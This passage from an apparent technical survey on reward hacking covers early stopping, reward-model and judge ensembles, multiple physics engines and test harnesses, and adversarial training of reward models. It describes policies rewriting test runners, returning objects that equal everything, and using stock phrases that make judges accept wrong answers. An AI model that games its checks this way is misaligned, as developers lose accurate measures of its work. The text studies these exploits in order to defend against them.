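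### What stopping gives up

Stopping early also ends legitimate learning. If a developer planned a run as long as DeepSeek's 10,400 steps but had to stop at step 80, they would complete less than 1% of it. Less is lost when true performance has already peaked, as it had by step 100 in Beigi and colleagues' run. But the flawed tests caused that peak, and performance might have kept improving with a sound test harness.

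The bug also remains after the run stops, and a policy that has learned an exploit can return to it quickly. At about step 180, when 40% of responses were hacks, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of their policy to the complete, secure tests. Within 20 steps its hacking rate had fallen to 6%, and honest performance recovered, but the warning score hardly changed. After 80 steps with correct rewards, they restored the flawed harness, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps instead of the original 164. A developer who stops to repair a harness would probably do better to resume from a checkpoint that predates the exploit.

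Closing only some of the loopholes did not help much. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three, the policy switched to the remaining loophole, and 60 steps later it was using it in 49% to 61% of its responses.

Early stopping helps least when the starting model already exploits the flaw. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, and failed at first only because they chose poor replacement tests. If those first attempts had succeeded, training would have reinforced them immediately.

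## When does scoring with several reward models help?

Scoring with several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. If an exploit gets a high score from one model, the others score it low, so the policy gets less reward for it. When all the models make the same mistake, the policy can exploit the ensemble as easily as a single model. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 found that ensembles reduced overoptimization. It is unclear whether those gains hold today, because the newest language-model judges share many of their errors and researchers have hardly tested panels of them in reinforcement learning.

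### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble usually combines its members' scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus an uncertainty penalty of λ times their variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean). Suppose a response exploits a blind spot in one of three reward models and scores 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The mean is 1.83, the minimum is 0.5 and the variance is 2.39, so at λ = 0.5 the penalized score is 0.64. The table compares this response with an honest one and with one that exploits a flaw in all three models.

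| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools one model | 4.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Honest | 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
| Fools all three | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

The mean ranks the first exploit above the honest response, and the other two rules rank it below. No rule helps against the last response. Its scores have zero variance, so the penalty is zero for any λ.

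Most errors are partly shared. Suppose that an ensemble has k members, that each member's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Then

error variance of the mean = σ² · [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (k − 1) / k

Averaging five reward models removes 80% of the error variance if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only 16% if the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.8. The expected disagreement between the models is also a fifth as large at ρ = 0.8 as at ρ = 0, so disagreement becomes a weaker warning sign as the errors become more alike. Adding models cannot reduce the error variance below ρσ², where σ² is the error variance of a single model.

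*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one expression, −β · ln E[exp(−r/β)], where the average is over the possible rewards. A large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. The first two terms of the expansion give the mean minus variance/(2β). In the example, β = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5. The full expression then gives 1.11, while the simple variance penalty is harsher and gives 0.64.

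The scores also need a common zero point. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so one model may score every response to some prompt 3 points higher than the others. Its score would then never be the minimum, and the variance across models would be high even though they rank the responses identically. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison toward zero.

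### Early gains with a gold reward model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adapted the design that Gao and colleagues had used to measure overoptimization. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of preference data and models, to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the labels. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, because human labelers disagree about that often. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, which differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples.

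The first test used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimization with either kind of label, but those that used the mean score overoptimized with noisy labels.

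In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large (β = 0.2), which substantially lowered the final gold reward.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble's members disagreed. With noisy labels, disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimized the mean score, but by only about 20% when it optimized the penalized score. This suggests that the policy optimizing the mean was exploiting individual members. An ensemble of four did about as well as one of five and noticeably better than one of three. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and the gains persisted with larger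 reward models and more data.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model may share biases with the proxies. If they all favor long answers more than people do, longer answers will count as an improvement in the experiment.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. To find out where an ensemble's diversity comes from, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They varied only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, to compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

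All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more in which response they ranked best. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different summaries from the same 16 more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining made more similar mistakes, giving each other's top choices higher scores than models with different pretraining did.

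Ensembles also worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, the summaries beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with separate fine-tuning only, and 85.3% with a single reward model, as judged by an even larger reward model. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. When policies were trained on a single reward model or on an ensemble with shared pretraining, those that moved far from the starting policy often got lower scores from the larger model than those that stayed closer. With separate pretraining, this happened only when the ensemble members were of the smallest size. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse.

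The larger judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a separate language model, as the judge, they found more hacking.

They then looked for changes in the policies' writing that every member had rewarded:

- As a helpful assistant, the policy learned to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the figure was about 50%.
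- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long. They also copied much more from the post, and the longest stretch of text in common roughly doubled.
- When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became short and vague and left out numbers.

The ensemble prevented none of these changes, even when its members were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

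Suppose, for example, that three reward models have learned from short summaries to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 characters. For a summary with 1,000 extra characters, the scores rise by 9, 10 and 11 points. The mean increase is 10, but the variance is only 0.67, so at λ = 0.5 the penalty removes 0.33 points. The penalized score would keep rising until the summary had 15,000 extra characters, and under the minimum rule the score would rise indefinitely.

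According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving reported in 2022 that a language reward model's error was only weakly related to the disagreement in its ensemble. Using disagreement to choose new examples to label worked no better than choosing them at random. They suspected that the ensemble's models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

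### Cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty

A full ensemble multiplies the memory and computation needed for scoring, and pretraining several language models takes far more computation. Three methods from 2024 are designed to avoid this.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build a reward-model ensemble from five low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a shared frozen network. Training the adapters changes only 1.25% as many parameters as Llama 2 7B has. Ordinary adapters were too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates, so they stack the adapters' matrices and add a term to the training loss that favors matrices pointing in different directions. The uncertainty penalty uses the standard deviation of the five scores instead of the variance.

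The penalty mattered more than the averaging. In a summarization task with a gold reward model, a policy trained on the mean of the diverse adapters still overoptimized badly. Adding the penalty eliminated overoptimization across four random seeds, and training ended with a lower proxy reward and a higher gold reward. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can also discourage good responses just because they look unusual.

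The second method needs only one reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure how unfamiliar a response is. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, e, and its last layer converts that list into a score. The uncertainty is

U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = cI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

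The sum runs over all responses in the reward model's training data, I is the identity matrix, and b and c are constants. Suppose e has two entries, c = 1, and all 99 training responses have e = (1, 0). A new response then has an uncertainty of 0.1b if its e is (1, 0) and b if its e is (0, 1).

Using U addresses the failure that Eisenstein and colleagues described, because U rises far from the training data even where several reward models would agree. It does not help if the reward model is wrong about responses like those in its training data, or if its internal representation makes an exploit look like one of them.

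Zhang and colleagues compared their uncertainty estimate from a single 7-billion-parameter reward model with an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, which has a similar total size. Their estimate rose steadily with the gap between proxy and gold reward, while the ensemble's disagreement on Reddit summaries did not, even with five members. Used as a penalty on each response, the single-model estimate produced better summaries than the ensemble in 64% of comparisons and worse ones in 26%. On assistant dialogues, it won 39.5% of comparisons and lost 31%. Their full method takes the worst plausible reward for the policy as a whole instead of for each response. On summaries, it beat a policy trained with adapter ensembles by 84% to 16%, but it had the advantage of good reference summaries. A version without them lost to the full method by 74% to 17%.

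*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained network, with different settings and data orders, then averages all their weights instead of their scores. The result is one network, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single reward model. A policy trained on the averaged model beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a separate preference model. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the policy's peak performance and delayed its later collapse but did not prevent it.

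Weight averaging works only when the reward models share their pretraining, because averaging networks trained separately from scratch does not produce a sensible network. It therefore rules out varying the pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. To recover some diversity, Ramé and colleagues start the reward models from different checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run. Averaging also leaves only one network, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

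*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than several final layers on a shared network. In the other experiments, ensembles also did better when their members had more parameters of their own.

### Language-model judges often err together

Many developers now use prompted language models as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the original source of the two-vote figure that Gupta and Joshi cite, tested whether a panel of models from competing companies guarantees variety. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

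The number of effective votes follows from the error variance above. It is the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

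The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel's votes were worth only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

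*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the measurement with the newer judges GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They were right on 91% to 93% of preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but their errors correlated at 0.56. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 model-prompt combinations that labeled products for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
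|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Choosing judges from different companies helped in one study but made little difference in two others. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the panel beat every individual judge. In Kohli's study, the difference was only about 0.05, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as leading models from the same one. Mixing leading models with small open ones gave more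 independent errors. A second copy of a judge trained with a different seed added only 0.11 votes.

A panel with more effective votes is not always more accurate, however. A weak judge may be independent simply because it makes many mistakes that the other judges don't. The mixed panel of 11 had nearly three times as many effective votes as the three leading models, but its majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

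The leading judges also share fewer errors in absolute terms. Two leading judges with 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with about 16% for two small open judges with 66% accuracy and a correlation of 0.20. But the correlation still means that when one leading judge is wrong about a pair, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. In reinforcement learning, a policy that learns to fool one leading judge therefore has a good chance of fooling the others.

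### Do the gains hold for current models?

There is little direct evidence on when scoring with several reward models helps. Coste, Eisenstein, Zhai, Zhang and their colleagues trained policies against reward models with at most 7 billion parameters, all now several generations old. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which runs to September 2026, lists combining judges among the defenses that nobody has tested inside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One method it describes estimates the judges' shared errors and corrects for them. This method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two short phrases that make judges accept wrong answers, but the tests used only fixed sets of responses.

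*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained a policy against an ensemble of three reward models based on Qwen3-1.7B, each trained on a different random resample of the data. The policy still hacked the reward, and keeping it closer to the reference policy in an earlier training stage did not make the later stage safer. The researchers used the ensemble's disagreement to analyze the hacking, not as a penalty during training. The result therefore shows that averaging three closely related models was not enough to prevent hacking, but it doesn't show whether an uncertainty penalty would have been.

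Requiring several judges to accept a response gives more protection than using the most robust judge alone only if the others reject some of the attacks that fool it. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. The rate was 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. If a response had to satisfy all four judges, these attacks would succeed at most 6.0% of the time, but o1 alone already keeps the rate that low.

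### Independence matters more than randomness

The successful ensembles helped because their members made different mistakes. A trained reward model is deterministic, so each member's mistakes were repeatable, and the ensembles were not averaging out random variation in scores.

Averaging several scores helps little unless their errors are at least partly independent. Averaging five sampled verdicts from one judge, for example, does not remove the judge's bias. Random labeling mistakes in the training data can also become shared errors if every ensemble member memorizes the same wrong labels. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the models' scores does not protect against this, whereas averaging their weights reduces the memorization. Coste and colleagues nevertheless found that ensembles that combine scores helped more with noisy labels than with clean ones, probably because their members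 had fitted the noise in different ways.

Two programs, such as simulators or test suites, could also serve as an ensemble if they do not contain the same bug.

Judges that err independently on ordinary responses can still be exploited through an error they share, because training concentrates on whatever errors remain. Suppose each of five judges accepts 10% of wrong responses, independently of the others, and all five also accept anything containing a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of wrong responses. A single judge accepts about 11% of wrong responses. Requiring all five to agree lowers this to about 1%, but nearly every wrong response that still passes contains the phrase, and training can reinforce the phrase if it comes up often enough.

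An average correlation can hide such a weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable. They recommend checking the judges on a small set of examples with trusted labels. For reinforcement learning, that set should include responses that have already fooled one judge, either in an earlier training run or in a deliberate attack. The share of these responses that also fools the other judges shows how well the ensemble would protect against a policy that finds the same exploit.

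## Can several simulators or test suites serve as an ensemble?

Several simulators or test suites can serve as an ensemble if their designs differ enough that no single exploit works on all of them. Three copies of one buggy test harness don't qualify, because they all return the same false pass. Training in several physics engines has helped a policy work in a new one, though those experiments did not measure reward hacking. For test harnesses, adding a check based on a different principle removed one shortcut during training, while adding more tests of the same kind has had mixed results.

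### One simulator with many settings

The cheapest way to get several simulators is to run one of them with different physical parameters. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained a simulated one-legged hopper this way. At each training step they drew 240 versions of the simulator, which could differ in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and ran the policy once in each. They then updated the policy using only the worst 10% of the runs. If η(p) is the policy's total reward with parameters p, the quantity to maximize is

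E[η(p) | η(p) ≤ Q]

where Q is the 10th percentile of η(p). This is a softer version of taking the minimum over an ensemble. Training on the worst runs from the beginning was unstable, so the first 100 steps used all of them.

Policies trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. A policy trained on a range of masses hopped well across the whole range, with almost no loss of performance at any one mass.

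Training on the worst runs should also discourage exploits that work only with some parameter values. For example, a legitimate gait might cover 10 meters in every version of a simulator, while a physics bug carries the robot 300 meters in some versions and 0 meters in the rest.

| Versions in which the bug works | Average distance using the bug | Average over the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
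| 80% | 240 m | 0 m |
| 95% | 285 m | 150 m |
| 100% | 300 m | 300 m |

Ordinary training would favor the bug in all three cases. Training on the worst runs favors the honest gait in the first case but not in the other two, because the bug has to fail in almost 10% of the versions before the honest gait does better.

Bugs in a simulator's code often belong in the last row. Changing the friction changes an input to the contact solver, the code that computes the forces between touching bodies, but not the code itself. *EPOpt* ran all of its versions in one physics engine, MuJoCo. The soft robots described earlier gained energy because the simulator's time steps were too coarse, and a different friction value would probably not have prevented this. Varying the time step might have, but designers would have had to suspect it first.

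Randomizing some simulator parameters can give some protection against errors in others. When Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass and varied only the other parameters, the policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass varied too. But a serious error in a parameter that nobody varies can also go unnoticed. *SKooP* (2026) trained policies for legged robots in the Isaac Gym engine with varied friction, added mass and pushes. Isaac Gym sets the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default, and this setting caused the policies to fail in MuJoCo.

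### Learned simulators

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its current state and action. Some of its errors come from gaps in the training data, where separately trained networks tend to make different predictions. Disagreement between the networks can therefore reveal errors that copies of a hand-written simulator would share.

Two methods use this idea to train policies on recorded data alone. *MOPO* (2020) trains an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state and how uncertain that prediction is, then subtracts a multiple of the largest predicted uncertainty from the reward. *MOReL* (2020) treats a state-action pair as unknown if the next states predicted by any two networks in its ensemble differ by more than a threshold.

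In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied MOPO's approach to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using the disagreement among five predictions as the penalty. With a weak penalty, the policy earned high rewards inside the learned simulator by exploiting its errors, but outside it the robot had collisions or could not walk. With a strong penalty, the policy stayed so close to familiar states that it learned too little. A penalty in between produced a policy that worked on the physical robot.

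*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined the released version of this system and found that each predictor shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so the five predictions were less independent than those of five separate models would be. Their disagreement was still a good guide to which predictions were worse. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90 after 100 simulated steps, or two seconds of walking. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with about 68% if disagreement measured error correctly.

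A stronger penalty could correct for a constant underestimate, but this underestimate grew with time. The disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 to cover 68% of outcomes after one step, and by 31 after 100 steps. Five separately trained networks were about twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident.

The penalty can also create a new way to earn reward. In some of Singh's simulators, the predictors disagreed more than in the released simulator, and the same penalty led policies to end their simulated episodes immediately. Singh's tests covered one robot and one gait on flat ground, and none used a physical robot.

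### Different physics engines

Engines written by different teams can differ in the solver itself. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to imitate 14 recorded motions. They used IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis for training and kept MuJoCo for testing. A run counted as a success if the average position error of the robot's body parts never exceeded half a meter. The table shows success rates without randomization of physical parameters.

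| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

A policy that performed nearly perfectly in the engine it was trained in often failed in another, even though Lei and colleagues had matched the engines' settings as closely as they could. Training in all three engines at once raised success in MuJoCo to 56.4%, much higher than training in IsaacSim or Genesis alone but only 6.4 percentage points higher than training in IsaacGym alone. Adding an engine did not always help, since the policy trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis did slightly worse in MuJoCo than the one trained only in Genesis.

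Lei and colleagues also compared multiple engines with parameter randomization, but only on one motion. Policies trained in one engine with randomized parameters succeeded in MuJoCo 10% of the time, as did a policy trained in two engines. A policy trained in all three always succeeded. Running the engines in parallel took 5.0 seconds per training step, versus 4.7 for the slowest engine alone. Training in the engines one after another worked less well because the policy forgot what it had learned earlier.

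These policies earned reward for following a recorded motion, which offers fewer opportunities for hacking than a reward for distance. The failures in the table therefore show how much a policy can depend on one engine, but not that it was exploiting a bug. A gait that exploits no bug can still fail in another engine if it is tuned to the first engine's contact forces.

How the scores are combined would matter more if one engine had an exploitable bug. *PolySim* trains on the average across engines. Suppose a bug carries a robot 300 meters in one engine and nowhere in the other two, while normal walking covers 10 meters in all three. The exploit's average would be 100 meters, ten times that of normal walking. Under a rule that used the minimum instead, the exploit would score zero and normal walking would score higher. However, a policy that could recognize the faulty engine from the robot's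 movement might use the bug there and walk normally in the other two. Its minimum would be 10 meters, the same as for normal walking, so the minimum rule would neither reward nor discourage the exploit.

Engines can also share errors. Lei and colleagues prove that a mixture of engines can be closer to reality than the best single engine, but they assume that real physics lies closer to some blend of the engines than to any one of them. That assumption fails if every engine makes the same simplification.

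*UniLab* (2026) moved policies in both directions between two engines, MotrixSim and MuJoCoUni, without retraining, and the policies' performance changed only slightly. Such agreement between engines is reassuring only if they do not share the relevant flaw.

Developers can also use the second engine only for testing. *SimEX* (2026) does this, with the second engine standing in for a physical robot. A coding agent builds control tools in one simulator, and the researchers test them in another with different physics code that the agent cannot inspect. The tools almost always failed at first but improved sharply after one trial and one repair. A held-out engine could also supply the separate measurement that early stopping needs. Once a policy trains on that engine's score, though, the policy can start to exploit that engine's bugs too.

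### Checking a restated task

A second check that tests the answer in a different way does for a test harness what a second physics engine does for a simulator. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, built such a check for the logic puzzles that Gupta and Joshi mention in their survey. Each puzzle describes several trains and says which ones are eastbound. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The original checker tests only the labels, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains.

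The second check renames the trains and cars but leaves their colors and other properties unchanged, then applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. A real rule still works, but a list fails because the trains it names no longer exist. This also catches lists written as rules, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". Both checks use the same procedure, so the diversity comes from the input. As with randomized friction, the method exposes only exploits that depend on what changes. The new names have to be unpredictable, or a policy could learn to list them too.

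Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to models from several companies and counted shortcut answers, which passed the first check but failed the second. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 184 shortcut answers and the larger GPT-5 gave one. On the whole set, GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Models not trained on verifiable rewards gave none, but two of the three Olmo models trained on them gave none either. OpenAI has also not published its models' full training methods, so these comparisons cannot show what caused the shortcuts.

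A training experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each check as its reward. With the original check as the reward, the scores from the two checks eventually separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

The renaming check therefore prevented this shortcut instead of just delaying it within the run. But Helff and colleagues measured hacking by the gap between the same two checks, so their measure would have missed a shortcut that passed both. Gupta and Joshi also point out that structural checks like this one are task-specific. Renaming works here because the names should not affect the answer, and developers would need to find a similar property for each new kind of problem.

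### More tests of the same kind

A larger test suite is a less radical change, because it still runs the program and compares its output with the expected answer. In Zhang's experiment, described earlier, a much larger suite removed an 8.37-point inflation of the training reward but improved results on new problems by only 0.2 points. Zhang specified the main analysis in advance and trained five copies of the model with each suite, without a KL penalty. The statistical upper limit on the improvement was 0.75 points, half the difference Zhang had defined in advance as meaningful.

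The original tests may still have accepted harmful mistakes, even though the difference was small. Zhang examined all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the stricter tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as invalid test inputs, time limits or stricter tests that rejected correct code. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the stricter ones, so these disputed programs received all the positive advantage in the group. However, the disputed share did not grow when Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps.

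On most problems, the stricter suite and the original had no tests in common, and 1.4% of the programs that earned a reward from the stricter suite failed the original tests. Requiring a program to pass both would catch more wrong programs. It would also reject more correct ones, but wrongful rejections usually do less damage in training than wrongful acceptances.

Comparing two suites is useful even before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded how often the suites disagreed. On the 77 problems where they disagreed, they also disagreed about 46% of the programs rewarded during later training, compared with 2% on the other problems. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of the disputed rewards.

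Stricter tests made a much larger difference in *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trained software-engineering agents on 4,889 tasks. Two runs used the same tasks and differed only in whether the test suites had been strengthened. The run with stronger tests led at every point of comparison and scored 59.1 in evaluation at step 200, while the other never exceeded 55.5 in 350 steps. Zhang used only problems that needed short functions, and warns that the result may not hold for longer tasks or larger models. The two studies differ in both task length and model size, so they do not show which matters more.

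### Submissions that rewrite the test runner

Extra tests help only if they run. Suppose a wrong program passes each test independently with probability 0.9. It passes all of 3 tests 73% of the time, but all of 105 tests only about once in 64,000 attempts. But a submission that replaces the function that runs the tests passes every time, however many tests there are, because the harness never compares its output with the right answers.

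Some flaws fall between weak tests and tampering because the submission doesn't tamper with anything, but the harness accepts weak evidence. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a harness that treats printed output as proof of correctness.

A second harness helps against tampering only if the submission cannot tamper with it in the same way. Two harnesses from different teams may load the same testing library, and a configuration file that changes how the library reports results would then corrupt the results of both. A better second harness would run the submission in a separate process, accept only plain data from it, and compare that data with the right answers somewhere the submission cannot write. This would defeat an overwritten test function, as well as an object that counts as equal to everything, because the object would have to be converted to ordinary text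 or numbers before the comparison.

If developers have a test harness that submissions cannot tamper with, they can use it alone as the reward. Combining it with a vulnerable harness adds little protection, but running both on a sample of submissions reveals which ones pass only by tampering.

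## Can exploits be found and trained away in advance?

Developers can find many exploits before training by attacking their own scorer, and in most experiments, fixing these exploits has made reward hacking less frequent or delayed it. They retrain a learned judge on the responses that fooled it, or fix the code if the scorer is a program. Both methods miss some exploits, and stronger attackers keep finding new ones.

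### Training an attacker against a reward model

Training an ordinary policy for too long is an inefficient way to find a reward model's flaws. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for three times the optimal number of steps, and many of its responses were still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Only 1.3% of its responses to test prompts combined an above-average score from the reward model with a very low gold score. Their method, Adv-RM, therefore trains a separate attacker policy to write bad responses that the reward model rates highly.

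Adv-RM uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, which can be a copy of the target trained with a different random seed. Both models' scores are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a response y to a prompt x, the attacker earns

R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

where T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to that prompt. A response that scores below T(x) earns its target score minus a large constant, so the attacker always does better by satisfying the target.

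The attacker's reward was the target's score minus λ times the second model's score, with λ between 8 and 12. Suppose a bad response scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model, and a good response scores 4 and 0.5. With λ = 1, the attacker's reward is 3 for the bad response and 3.5 for the good one, so it would learn to write good responses that the target merely overrates. With λ = 10, the rewards are 21 and −1, so it would learn to write bad responses. In tests with a gold reward model, weighting the two models equally cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

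After training the attacker, Bukharin and colleagues keep the responses that scored above T(x) and caused unusually strong disagreement between the two models. They pair each one, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response from the starting model as the preferred one, so nobody has to label the comparisons. They add about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

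Disagreement between the two models works better here as a sign of bad responses than it does as a penalty during training. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 on the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 on ordinary ones.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading public reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the attacker's response higher but the evaluator preferred the other one.

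| Reward model | Human evaluators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Example of what scored well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Leaving out punctuation |

The language-model evaluators may understate the success rate because the same responses can fool them too. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so developers have to repeat the search for each reward model.

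Retraining mainly delayed reward hacking. In training on real preference data, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model setup, their best performance rose only slightly. The stopping point therefore matters less with Adv-RM, which makes early stopping easier. Adv-RM also took three times as much computation as ordinary training (672 GPU-hours instead of 224). Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, probably because the examples were too similar. If both reward models overrate the same bad response, the attacker gets little reward for finding it.

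### Auditing the reward during training

A reward model's internal activations may reveal an exploit that its score does not. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against a fixed reward model. A "Hacker" policy earns reward for high scores and for avoiding detection. An "Auditor", a small classifier that reads the reward model's activations, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good responses. Its examples of exploits are Hacker responses that score higher than the human-preferred response but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction.

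They then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward

R(x, y)·Aᵞ

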